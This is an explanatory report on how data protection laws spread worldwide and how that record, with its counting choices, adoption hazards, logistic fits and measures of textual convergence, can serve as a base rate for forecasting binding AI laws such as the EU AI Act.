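# The Worldwide Spread of Data Protection Laws as a Base Rate for Forecasting Binding AI Rules

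## What was counted as data protection laws spread, and what would be the AI equivalent?

A data protection law, also called a data privacy law, is a national law that sets general rules for collecting, using and disclosing personal data. Sweden enacted the first in 1973. *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) lists 172 countries with such a law by March 2025, an average of 3.3 new countries a year over 52 years. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has surveyed these laws every two years since 2011.

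Many of the 172 data protection laws borrow from European Union (EU) legislation. Governments are now writing laws for artificial intelligence (AI), and the EU has again moved early with a comprehensive one. Forecasters therefore use the spread of data protection laws to estimate how fast, and how uniformly, binding AI rules will spread. This comparison requires knowing which kinds of laws were counted in the 172 and which AI laws are equivalent to them.

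### Base rates, diffusion and convergence

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a starting point. Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will open on time. Of 40 lines built in the country over thirty years, 10 opened on time, a base rate of 25%. But the new line's contractor built 8 of those 40, and 6 of the 8 opened on time, a base rate of 75%. Both figures are correct, so the forecaster has to judge which class the new line belongs to, because no formula can determine it. Forecasting AI statutes involves the same choice, since they could be classed with privacy laws, product safety rules or controls on a hazardous industry such as nuclear power.

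A useful base rate for the spread of laws is the adoption hazard, the share of countries still without a law that enact one in a given year. If 100 countries have no law in January and 5 of them enact one by December, the hazard is 5%. A yearly count of new laws doesn't account for the shrinking pool of countries without one. Five new laws in a year is a hazard of about 3% if 150 countries had no law at the start, but about 17% if only 30 did.

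Diffusion is the spread of a policy among governments when one government's choice affects another's. A rising count of laws does not establish diffusion. Computers reached tax offices and banks in many countries in the same decades, and some parliaments would probably have legislated on personal data without a foreign example. Diffusion can happen in several ways. Emulation means copying another country's law without waiting to see how it works, while learning means adopting a law after observing its results elsewhere and judging them good. Commercial pressure can also spread laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. The prospect of such a decision gives foreign governments a reason to legislate. The broader term "Brussels effect" covers any spread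 of EU rules abroad, whether governments copy them (de jure) or firms voluntarily apply them worldwide (de facto).

Convergence means that countries' rules become more alike in text, substance or enforcement. Diffusion does not guarantee it. Two governments may take the idea of a privacy law from the same neighbour but write very different laws, or write nearly identical laws but enforce them very differently. A count of countries with privacy laws does not measure how similar the laws or their enforcement are.

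### Five decades or three

The series starts with Sweden's Data Act of 1973. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature. This treaty commits its parties to basic data protection principles. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to have a law meeting common standards, and it restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, replaced the Directive with a single text that binds directly in every member state.

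People who speak of a three-decade record count from the Directive in 1995. From then on, foreign governments faced a European standard with commercial consequences, so these are the relevant years for a forecaster who expects European AI rules to influence other countries in a similar way.

The shorter window leaves out the early adopters. *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (Greenleaf, 2015) gives the year of each country's first law. Sixteen of the EU's present 27 members had one before 1995, as did the United States, Israel, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None of them was responding to the Directive's transfer rule. They are also the only evidence on how a new kind of statute spreads in its first years, which is the stage that AI legislation has reached. The full series is therefore better for studying early spread, while the series since 1995 suits questions about the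 influence of a European model.

### 172 countries, or 144

In January 2025, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted 144 countries in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. That was 28 fewer than Greenleaf counted in his list, which closed two months later.

Greenleaf (2013) set out his counting rules in *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws*, when the total was near 100. He drew the minimum content of a "data privacy law" largely from Convention 108 and the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He defined countries broadly, to include separate legal jurisdictions, so his 2015 tables have rows for Guernsey, Jersey, Greenland, Hong Kong, Macao and even the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law.

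He also uses a broad standard for what counts as a law. The tables include the United States because of the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but not companies, and Malaysia, whose statute covers only the private sector. He counts a law once it is enacted, even if it never takes effect. The Seychelles, for example, entered the series in 2003 with an act that was still not in force in January 2015.

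The IAPP counts a country only if it has a comprehensive national law. That excludes the United States, which Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey list among the most populous countries without one, along with Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran and Iraq.

Figures from 2023 suggest, roughly, that most of the gap comes from whether a count includes territories and other non-members of the UN, such as Guernsey. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (Swift, 2023) compared Greenleaf's total at the time, 162, with the 137 that the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found among 194 countries. Greenleaf also reported that 36 of the 193 UN member states had neither a law nor a bill, and that at least 20 more countries had only a bill. Subtracting both groups from 193 leaves about 137 member states with a law, which matches UNCTAD's figure. Some 25 of the 162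 must then have been territories or other non-members. If the 172 includes a similar number, about 147 UN members remain, within three of the IAPP's total. The counters therefore largely agree on how many sovereign states have a law, although they differ on which ones, as the case of the United States shows.

Counting territories as well as sovereign states can make it look as if many new laws have passed. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* summarises a later edition of the IAPP's own directory, which lists 179 of 240 jurisdictions as having data protection frameworks, 35 more than the 144 of January 2025. But 179 of 240 is 75%, and 144 of roughly 195 sovereign states is 74%. The share hardly changed, which suggests that most of the increase came from adding territories to the list.

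Definitions also affect the measured speed. *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, an earlier IAPP article by Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer, put the rise at 17 countries in seven years, from 120 in 2017 to 137. Greenleaf found 17 new countries between February 2021 and March 2023 alone. The IAPP's starting figure may explain the difference. Greenleaf's wider series stood at 109 in January 2015 and 132 in 2019, so it would have been at about 120 in 2017, and the IAPP's comparison may begin under one set of rules and end under another. The World Privacy Forum's *Global Table of Countries with Data Privacy Laws, Treaties, or Conventions* uses different rules again. It follows the UN's standard list of countries and areas for statistical use, and adds Taiwan and Kosovo because both have comprehensive laws. A forecaster does best to use the same source's counts throughout.

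None of these totals reflects what a country does after its first law. Greenleaf's series counts each country once, in the year of that law, so Sweden is a 1973 adopter although it now applies the GDPR. This limitation matters more as the number of newcomers shrinks. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) judged for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than first laws.

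### The EU AI Act and three tiers of AI law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the closest AI equivalent to the GDPR. Its main part regulates uses of AI according to four levels of risk, described in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are lawful but subject to heavy duties. Limited-risk uses mainly require disclosure, and the Act places almost no requirements on minimal-risk uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses.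 It places duties on the models' developers, with additional safety duties for the most capable models. This chapter is the part of the Act that applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which few developers make.

Few other governments have written anything so broad, and existing trackers of AI policy mix very different things. Simpson, Denney and colleagues, in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, include comprehensive legislation, laws for single uses, national strategies and voluntary guidelines, and they cover only a subset of jurisdictions. They also observe that governments often begin with a strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later, if at all. A count of countries "with AI policy" would therefore be large and would reveal little about binding rules. An AI count that can stand beside the privacy count has to leave out strategies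 and guidelines, and then separate the statutes into tiers:

- **Tier (a), any AI statute.** An act of a legislature written for AI, including one that only promotes the industry or regulates a single use.
- **Tier (b), a binding general AI law with penalties.** A statute that places enforceable duties on developers or users across many sectors, with sanctions for breach.
- **Tier (c), binding safety duties on frontier developers.** Enforceable obligations on the companies that build the most capable models, such as testing for severe risks or reporting serious incidents.

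A "binding AI law" is any statute written for AI that places enforceable duties on developers or users. This includes everything in tiers (b) and (c), and the single-use laws in tier (a) that carry enforceable duties, but not acts that only promote AI. A law can belong to tier (c) without belonging to tier (b), because a legislature could bind only a handful of frontier developers. The AI Act belongs to both tiers.

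The tiers don't measure how severe a law is. South Korea's AI Basic Act is in tier (b) with the EU's AI Act, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood puts its maximum fine at 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. Fines under the EU law can reach €35 million, more than a thousand times the Korean maximum, or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

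Tier (b) is the nearest equivalent of Greenleaf's count of 172. Tier (a) is too loose because his definition requires a law to contain a basic set of principles, and an act that promotes the AI industry contains nothing comparable. Tier (b) is a little too strict because his tables include laws that cover only one sector and laws not yet in force. Tier (c) has no counterpart in the privacy surveys, which record laws that apply to very large numbers of organisations and don't separate out rules aimed at a few companies.

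National counts also miss American state law. Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) describes a Texas statute, in effect since January 2026, that lets the state's attorney general enforce bans on practices such as social scoring and the manipulation of human behaviour. Since May 2024, a Utah act has required certain disclosures from businesses that use generative AI. Neither law makes the United States an adopter in a national count, just as California's privacy law does not put the country on the IAPP's list. This omission could be serious for tier (c), because several leading frontier developers are American and one state's law might reach more of them than the laws of fifty other countries. A second measure, coverage, is therefore necessary. It is the share of frontier AI development that binding rules reach, regardless of how many countries have such rules.

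### One European adopter or 27

Privacy surveys list each EU member state separately. The IAPP's *Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* (2025) has an entry for each, with a note that the GDPR applies there, and Greenleaf's tables give each its own row. AI trackers tend to list the EU as a single jurisdiction, as the IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2026) does.

Counting the EU as one adopter or as 27 changes every figure that depends on the number of adopters. With only the EU and South Korea included, tier (b) has either two members or 28. If the EU counts as 27, its adoption of the AI Act in 2024 equals about eight years of new privacy laws at Greenleaf's long-run average. The adoption hazard for that year is 14% if 27 of 193 UN members adopt, but 0.6% if the EU is one adopter in a pool of 167.

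Greenleaf counted each EU member state separately, but counting the EU's AI rules as 27 government decisions to regulate AI would make diffusion look far faster than it has been. By the dates in his 2015 tables, today's members entered the privacy count over thirty years, from Sweden in 1973 to Croatia and Estonia in 2003, and most of those that acted before the Directive did so by separate national decisions. All 27 entered the AI count together, through one EU legislative procedure.

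The EU is therefore better counted as one adopter when measuring how quickly governments decide, and as 27 when measuring how many countries a law applies in. A forecaster has to use the same convention for data protection laws and AI rules. Counting the EU as one adopter reduces Greenleaf's total from 172 to 146.

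## How fast did data protection laws spread?

Data protection laws spread slowly for about twenty years and then fast. In *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, Greenleaf and Cottier (2020) counted 10 countries adopting their first such law in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s. The total number of countries with a law doubled in each decade between 1980 and 2010. It rose by a little over three quarters in the 2010s, to 142, which left too few countries without a law for it to double again.

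The table combines those decade totals with counts Greenleaf announced at various dates. It treats each EU member state as a separate country, as he does.

| Date | Countries with a law |
|---|---|
| End of 1973 | 1 |
| End of 1979 | 10 |
| End of 1989 | 20 |
| End of 1999 | 40 |
| End of 2009 | 80 |
| Early 2012 | 89 |
| End of 2019 | 142 |
| March 2022 | 157 |
| March 2023 | 162 |
| March 2025 | 172 |
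| January 2026 | 176 |

The long-run average of 3.3 new countries a year fits no decade well. The average was 6.2 a year in the 2010s, and Greenleaf puts it at 5.4 a year since 2020, so the pace has already passed its peak when averaged by decade.

Growth has also been uneven since 2020. In *Global data privacy laws 2021*, Greenleaf (2021) counted 145 countries with laws at the end of 2020, only three more than a year earlier, and blamed Covid-19 for slowing legislatures. In *Now 157 Countries*, Greenleaf (2022) found that twelve more countries enacted laws between the start of 2021 and mid-March 2022. The pace then settled at about five new countries a year.

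The only running count for the months since March 2025 is in Greenleaf's (2026) posts on the social network Bluesky, where he numbered Gambia 173rd, Djibouti 174th and Burundi 176th. Bangladesh, which issued a data protection ordinance in 2025, is presumably 175th. These numbers are provisional. Gambia's bill still needed the president's assent when he counted it, and he dated Djibouti's law to January 2025, although the official text he linked to is dated July.

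A separate count by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Catch Up on Privacy Around the World on Data Privacy Day 2021!* (2021), shows a similar pace but a lower total. It listed 133 jurisdictions with general privacy laws in January 2021, twelve fewer than Greenleaf. Sixty of those laws dated from the previous ten years, compared with about 57 in Greenleaf's series. Half of the sixty came in the last five of those years, so the firm's figures show no acceleration within the decade, with an average of six new laws a year in each half.

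### How much the early numbers have moved

Greenleaf's counts tend to be too low when first published, because he sometimes finds a law years after its enactment and then adds it to the year in which it passed. The ten additions that Greenleaf and Cottier reported for 2019 were laws "enacted or located" since the previous edition. Greenleaf counted 89 laws in early 2012, but his 2015 tables list 97 dated 2011 or earlier. In September 2013 he announced the 100th and 101st laws, from Kazakhstan and South Africa, but the 2015 tables list 108 by the end of that year. A few of those seven extra laws may have passed in the last months of 2013, but he must have found others later.

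The decade totals are more stable. A tally of the 2015 tables by year gives 9 countries at the end of 1979, 21 at the end of 1989, 42 at the end of 1999 and 80 at the end of 2009, each within two of Greenleaf and Cottier's figure. The count rose from 142 at the end of 2019 to 172 in March 2025, which is 30 new countries in 5.2 years, or 5.8 a year. Greenleaf's own rate of 5.4 a year implies about 28, probably because he moved about two laws back into earlier years.

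These revisions don't change the overall pattern, but they affect comparisons between new and old counts. Growth from 89 countries in early 2012 to 142 in 2019 averages about 6.7 countries a year, but only about 5.6 if the 2012 count is revised to 97.

### From Europe outwards

The 2015 tables also allow a count by region. Greenleaf's "Europe" is wide, and includes Russia, Azerbaijan and Greenland.

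| First law enacted | Europe | Americas and Caribbean | Asia and Pacific | Africa | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980s | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 15 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000s | 17 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2010 to January 2015 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

For two decades, data protection laws were mostly European. European countries enacted 17 of the first 21, and the United States, Israel, Canada and Australia enacted the other four. South Korea enacted the first Asian law in 1994, Chile the first Latin American one in 1999 and Cape Verde the first African one in 2001. By 2010 nearly every European country had a law, and most of the growth since then has come from Africa, the Americas and Asia.

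The number of African countries with data protection laws rose from 17 in the 2015 tables to 31 of the African Union's 55 members by January 2020. Of the ten most recent additions that Greenleaf and Cottier described at that time, six were African, three Central Asian and one Caribbean. The three Central Asian laws left Mongolia as the only country in that region without one. The laws thus spread partly in regional waves, each starting later than the one before, and a region that had gone decades without such laws could still adopt them.

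### The adoption hazard, decade by decade

Fewer countries adopted data protection laws per year in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but far fewer still lacked one. The adoption hazard, which is the rate of adoption among countries without a law, therefore does not show the same slowdown.

Calculating the adoption rate requires a pool, the number of countries that could have adopted a law. Greenleaf's series gives no official figure, but two of his statements imply similar ones. His 2023 totals for countries with a law, with only a bill and with neither add up to about 218. Greenleaf (2025) wrote in a June post that at 5.2 new countries a year the laws could be universal in eight years, which implies a pool of about 214. The estimates below therefore assume a pool of 215, with 200 as an alternative in case some countries never legislate.

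The hazard for a period is the number of new adopters divided by the number of country-years without a law. In the 2010s, for instance, 62 countries adopted a law, which reduced the number without one from 135 to 73. The average of those two figures is 104, or 1,040 country-years over the decade. Dividing 62 by 1,040 gives a hazard of 6.0% a year.

| Period | New countries | Average number without a law (pool of 215) | Hazard, pool of 215 | Hazard, pool of 200 |
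|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 10 | 210 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1980s | 10 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 20 | 185 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 2000s | 40 | 155 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 2010s | 62 | 104 | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| January 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 58 | 9.9% | 13.4% |

The hazard, meaning the share of countries without a data protection law that adopt one in a given year, stayed at around half a percent for the first seventeen years. It then roughly doubled every decade until 2020 and has been steady since. Counting 215 countries in total, it was about 10% both before and after March 2022, although the number of new laws per year fell between those periods. At that rate, half of the countries still without a law would adopt one within seven years.

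The choice of pool hardly affects the early figures but changes the latest one by a third, because a difference of 15 countries is large when only 43 are left. The early rows also contain an uncorrected error, because many of today's countries, including Slovenia and Kazakhstan, were not independent in the 1970s. Using a pool of 170 for those years would raise the 1970s hazard to about 0.9%, which is still less than a tenth of the current rate.

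Counting the EU as one adopter would not change the last two rows, because all 27 current members had a law by 2003 and so are in neither the adopters nor the remaining pool after 2010. The hazard for the 1970s falls to about 0.2% without today's EU members, which make up six of the nine countries that the 2015 tables date to that decade. The hazard for the 1980s stays near 0.5% because most of that decade's new adopters were outside today's EU.

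### Fitting a logistic curve

Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual adopters have joined, and slow again near the end. It has three parameters. K is the ceiling, the number that will eventually adopt. The midpoint m is the date at which half of K have done so, and r is the growth rate. The number of adopters N at time t is

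N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Rearranging makes it easy to fit by hand:

ln(N / (K − N)) = r(t − m)

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of countries with a law to countries that will adopt one later. If the spread is logistic, this logarithm rises in a straight line with slope r.

This calculation assumes a ceiling of 200 countries. At the end of 2009, 80 countries had a law and 120 were still to adopt one, and ln(80/120) is −0.41. In March 2025, the counts were 172 and 28, and ln(172/28) is 1.82. The logarithm rose by 2.22 (before rounding) in 15.2 years, so r is 0.146, or about 0.15. The logarithm reaches zero at the midpoint of 100 countries, which falls 0.41/0.146, or 2.8, years after the end of 2009, in late 2012. A least-squares line through five of Greenleaf's counts between 2009 and 2025 has the same slope and a midpoint in early 2013. Both estimates are close to the actual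 date of the 100th law, which was 2012 according to the 2015 tables and 2013 according to the count at the time.

The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on the growth rate, r. The logarithm is ln(1/9), or −2.20, at 10% and +2.20 at 90%. At 0.146 a year, that increase of 4.39 takes 30 years. With a ceiling of 215, the same two counts give a growth rate of 0.126, a midpoint in early 2014 and a span of 35 years.

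The curve does reasonably well within the period used for the fit. It gives 148 countries for the end of 2019, against an actual 142, and 160 for March 2022, against 157. It fails when extended back before that period, because its figures are much too low. It gives 2 countries for the end of 1979, when there were 10, 7 for 1989, when there were 20, and 27 for 1999, when there were 40.

The cause is the logistic formula's assumption that the hazard grows in exact proportion to the number of earlier adopters, since it equals r multiplied by the share of the ceiling already reached. An average of about 15 countries had a law during the 1980s, which implies a hazard of 1.1%, but the actual hazard was half that. The curve therefore climbs too steeply through the 1980s and 1990s, and it has to start too low to reach 80 in 2009. The formula also cannot account for Sweden, the first adopter, because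 it gives a hazard of zero when no country has a law.

The first two or three decades of the privacy series did not contain enough information to predict the next two, and a logistic curve fitted to them would have looked more precise than it was. Suppose a forecaster in January 2000 had fitted the same curve, with the same ceiling of 200, to the 10 countries of 1979 and the 40 of 1999. The growth rate would have been 0.078, about half the later value, and the projection for March 2025 would have been 128 countries, when the actual number was 172. A real forecaster would also have had to guess the ceiling, since nobody in 2000 knew it would be near 200.

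### Scoring two forecasts

Real forecasts made near the middle of the curve were much more accurate. In 2013 Greenleaf expected data privacy laws to be ubiquitous within a decade, meaning that almost all of the economically more significant countries would have one, as would most others. Swift reported that ten years later Greenleaf declared this point reached, on the grounds that only 18% of UN members had neither a law nor a bill. This test is slightly lenient because it counts bills. About 71% of UN members had an enacted law in 2023, which still satisfies "most others". Whether almost all of the economically more significant countries had one depends largely on how one classifies the United States.

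In January 2020, Greenleaf and Cottier made the more exact prediction that over 200 countries, including self-governing territories, would have data privacy laws by the end of the 2020s if the trajectory continued. Adding as many countries as in the 2010s would have brought the total to 204. Passing 200 required at least 59 new countries in ten years, or 5.9 a year.

The series stayed almost exactly on that line for five years. By March 2025, 30 new countries had passed laws, against the 31 needed to keep pace. By January 2026 the count was 34 against 36. To pass 200 on time, 25 more countries would have to legislate in just under four years, or 6.3 a year. That is faster than the average of the 2010s, and the pool of countries without a law is only about a third as large as it was at the start of that decade.

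Several extrapolations for the end of 2029 all fall short:

| Assumption | Countries with a law, end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 5.4 new countries a year from March 2025 | 198 |
| Hazard stays at 10% a year, pool of 215 | 189 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 215 | 189 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 200 | 185 |

The straight line gives the highest figure because it doesn't account for the shrinking number of countries without a law. A total between 185 and 198 looks most likely, so the forecast will probably miss by at most 15 countries, which is a small error for a ten-year projection.

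A pending bill is a fair sign that a country will eventually pass a data protection law, but it doesn't reliably show when. Greenleaf found official bills in at least 20 further countries in 2013, 21 in January 2015, at least 23 in early 2021 and at least 20 in 2023. The number of pending bills hardly changed while five or six countries a year enacted laws. If most laws were first counted as pending bills, a bill stays pending for about four years on average, though individual cases vary widely. Brazil was consulting on a draft in January 2015 and enacted its law in 2018. Ecuador was preparing a bill that same month and enacted its law in 2021. Turkey's bill dated from 2003 and became law in 2016. In Barbados, a draft from 2005 had made no known progress ten years later.

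### Fewer first laws, more revisions

As fewer countries remain without a data protection law, more of the legislative work goes into revising existing laws. Greenleaf's survey for 2019 and 2020 found that 13 countries had passed their first law, at least 13 others had updated or replaced theirs, and at least 11 more had bills to do so. Including countries with bills for a first law, he counted nearly 60 with some legislative activity in those two years. Greenleaf ranked revisions above first laws for the first time in his survey for 2023 and 2024, but he still found 12 countries that had passed their first law, almost as many as in 2019 and 2020.

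Some of these revisions are large. Malaysia enacted one of Asia's earlier laws in 2010, brought it into force only in 2013 and reformed it in 2024, after which Greenleaf still called it a poor law, though an improving one. Simpson notes that the European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR nearly ten years after its passage. Revisions can also weaken a law without lowering the count of first laws.

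Greenleaf has become less confident about where the trend is heading. In *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws*, Greenleaf (2026) writes that the laws have reached an "impasse" in their conflict with surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data, and asks whether recent developments in the United States will change the trend. Progress on international agreements has already slowed. In August 2025, Greenleaf reported that only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had joined its data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, although 31 had a national law by early 2020. In May 2025, an updated version of the Council of Europe's Convention 108 was still five ratifications short of taking effect.

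The count of first laws shows no sign of an impasse so far. Four countries enacted their first data protection laws in the ten months after March 2025, about the same rate as in the previous three years. But he worries mainly about whether the laws restrain companies, and a country can enact a law without enforcing it.

### The United States, federal and state

The largest holdout is the United States, which Greenleaf counts but which has no comprehensive federal data protection law for companies. Congress has considered several, including the American Privacy Rights Act, which was introduced in 2024 and failed to advance, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026). The IAPP's *US State Privacy Laws Overview* (2025) says that this bill and an earlier one, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, both set off a debate about whether a federal law should preempt, or override,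 state laws. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill that would preempt most state privacy laws, without Democratic support, according to *State privacy law* (2026), an unsigned online tracker.

Meanwhile, the states have passed their own laws. California enacted the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and no other state followed until 2021. Ropes & Gray's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025) reported that 20 states had such laws by the end of 2025. No state enacted one that year, which Francis and Stauss's *Retrospective* (2025) had expected to be the first without a new law since 2020. The spread resumed in 2026, when Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont all enacted laws between March and June.

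Byte Back (2026) therefore counts 24 states. The IAPP's trackers listed 23 in June 2026, according to CDS (2026). The difference is probably Florida, which some counts leave out because its law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The four new laws are not yet in force. They take effect between January 2027 (Louisiana and Oklahoma) and January 2028 (Vermont), according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

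In about eight and a half years, 24 of 50 states adopted data protection laws, an average of 2.8 states a year and a hazard of about 7% a year. But California was the only state with a law from 2018 to 2020, and 19 more states adopted one from 2021 to 2024, at a hazard of about 12% a year.

All 50 states have adopted an older kind of privacy law, the breach-notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when their data has leaked. California enacted the first in 2002 and every state had one by 2018, an average of about three states a year. If the states had adopted these laws at an even pace, the hazard would have averaged 12.5% a year, and it was higher if most of them adopted early. Congress passed no general breach-notification law in that period, even though every state did.

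Both kinds of state law spread much faster than national laws did at the same stage. Three years after California passed its privacy law, other states were passing their own at a rate that countries did not approach until more than four decades after Sweden's law. The states had advantages that the early countries lacked, including California's finished text and a GDPR already in force. They also share a legal system and a national market, so their pace is a poor guide to how quickly separate countries follow one another.

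## How alike did the laws become, and did countries copy or learn?

Forecasters who expect AI rules to be similar across countries, as well as to spread quickly, need to know how much the privacy laws have in common. Researchers have compared the laws' wording, the rights and duties they create and, less often, their enforcement.

### A shared core with different additions

In 2012 Greenleaf counted 89 data protection laws, 39 of them outside Europe, and tested how closely those 39 followed European standards. He compared the two European standards, Convention 108 and the 1995 Directive, with the OECD's guidelines and the privacy framework of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. He used the main features that distinguished the European standards as markers of European influence, and recorded which markers each law contained. He excluded principles common to all four standards because a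 country could have taken them from any of the four.

Zhang (2025) adapted this method in *The EU's Digital Footprint*. Her list of European elements includes an independent regulator, extra safeguards for sensitive data, a duty to destroy or anonymise data after a set period, and limits on transfers to countries with inadequate protection.

*The European model* (Saliou 2021), an article for the French data protection regulator, reports that Greenleaf found 32 of the 39 laws very similar to the Directive. Greenleaf examined only 33 of the 39, so that figure would mean that all but one of those passed. He concluded more cautiously that most of the 39 strongly resembled European laws, at least superficially and on paper. The laws of Vietnam, Malaysia and India, for example, did not cover the public sector. A yes-or-no score also treats weak and strong regulators the same.

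Nieuwesteeg (2016), in *Quantifying Key Characteristics of 71 Data Protection Laws*, coded six features of laws inside and outside Europe, using summaries that the law firm DLA Piper published in 2013 and 2014. Despite the title, eight of the 71 countries and territories had no data protection law.

| Feature | Countries and territories, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Notice or consent before collecting data | 65 |
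| Fines | 61 |
| A data protection regulator | 58 |
| Criminal penalties | 38 |
| Duty to report data breaches | 21 |
| Compulsory data protection officer in every organisation | 17 |

The figure of 21 for breach notification is weak evidence against convergence, because Europe had not yet made the duty part of its template, although 47 of the 50 American states already had it. Only seven of the 24 EU members in the sample required organisations to report breaches, and Nieuwesteeg expected the total to reach 39 once the GDPR made the duty compulsory across the EU. Similarly, only four of the 24 EU members required every organisation to have a data protection officer.

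Nieuwesteeg also ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding features that tend to occur together. It separated basic features (a regulator, collection rules and fines) from additions (data protection officers, breach notification and criminal penalties). The additions were more common in recently amended laws. By the early 2010s, then, countries shared a core that was also in the Directive, but differed on the newer duties.

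The GDPR then made several of those additions part of the European model. In MLex's *The GDPR at five* (2023), Greenleaf counted up to 67 countries outside Europe whose laws showed significant GDPR influence. The upper figure includes countries that passed or revised laws shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and already included ideas such as data portability, the right to move one's data to another provider. His 2015 tables list 53 European countries, so about 109 of the 162 countries with a law in early 2023 were outside Europe, and 67 is roughly 60% of those.

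A law can be influenced by the GDPR without closely resembling it. Greenleaf told Swift that the GDPR was generally the most important influence on a country's new or revised law, but that the parts countries emulated varied widely. He judged that it had substantially influenced most of the twelve first laws passed between the start of 2021 and March 2022, though he also found differences between them.

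Saliou describes Asian governments choosing from the GDPR "à la carte". By 2021 seven Asian states had adopted data portability or were considering it, but only China, South Korea and Thailand had adopted or considered a duty on foreign companies to appoint a local representative. China adopted much of the GDPR's consumer protection but rejected its founding idea that privacy is a fundamental right, according to a 2022 study by Rogier Creemers that Zhang cites. Selective copying also happened before the GDPR and outside Asia. Tunisia modelled its law on France's but exempted public bodies from duties on data processing.

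### Measuring the wording

In *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, McNicholas and Crum (2024) compared the texts of the laws, using data on 148 adopters. They concluded that the texts have become more similar over time, as more countries enact a simplified version of the European model.

Two of their measures, the Jaccard distance and the cosine distance, start by breaking each text into small pieces, such as single words or short runs of words. Both run from 0, for identical texts, to 1, for texts with no pieces in common.

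The Jaccard distance considers only which pieces appear. If X and Y are the sets of different pieces in the two texts, it is one minus the share of all those pieces that the texts have in common:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The cosine distance also considers how often each piece appears. A and B are lists of counts, one number for each piece:

Cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

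Suppose one country's entire law reads "Data must be accurate and data must be secure", and another's reads "Data must be accurate". Together, the two laws use six different words (data, must, be, accurate, and, secure) and share the first four. The Jaccard distance is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33.

For the cosine distance, the word counts are (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) in the longer law and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in the shorter. Multiplying the counts word by word and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √15, or 3.87, for the longer law and √4, or 2, for the shorter. The cosine distance is therefore 1 − 7/(3.87 × 2), or 0.10. It is lower than the Jaccard distance because the shorter law contains every word that the longer one repeats.

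These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, so McNicholas and Crum also measured pairs of texts whose relationship historians already know. The table compares the average pair of data protection laws with those pairs.

| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and the UK's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and the UK's of 2000 (known influence) | 0.632 | 0.162 |
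| **Average pair of data protection laws** | **0.752** | **0.386** |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italian hearsay rule of 1988 and US federal hearsay rules (known influence) | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US and German tax rules for charities (unrelated) | 0.926 | 0.795 |

Two data protection laws picked at random are thus about as close as the first American copyright act was to its British ancestor. They are clearly similar, but far from copies. Some of the similarity comes from the subject, since any two privacy laws will repeat phrases such as "personal data". The Jaccard scale is also of little use at its upper end, where the related Italian and American hearsay rules score almost the same as the unrelated tax rules.

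Some laws are near-copies of others. McNicholas and Crum treated a pair as similar if its Jaccard distance was below 0.69 or its cosine distance below 0.2, limits that the Indian and Singaporean examples both meet. About 14% of pairs passed the Jaccard test, but only 1.4% passed the cosine test. This tenfold difference is a reason for caution about any single figure for how many countries copied. McNicholas and Crum also found more near-copies than at any earlier point.

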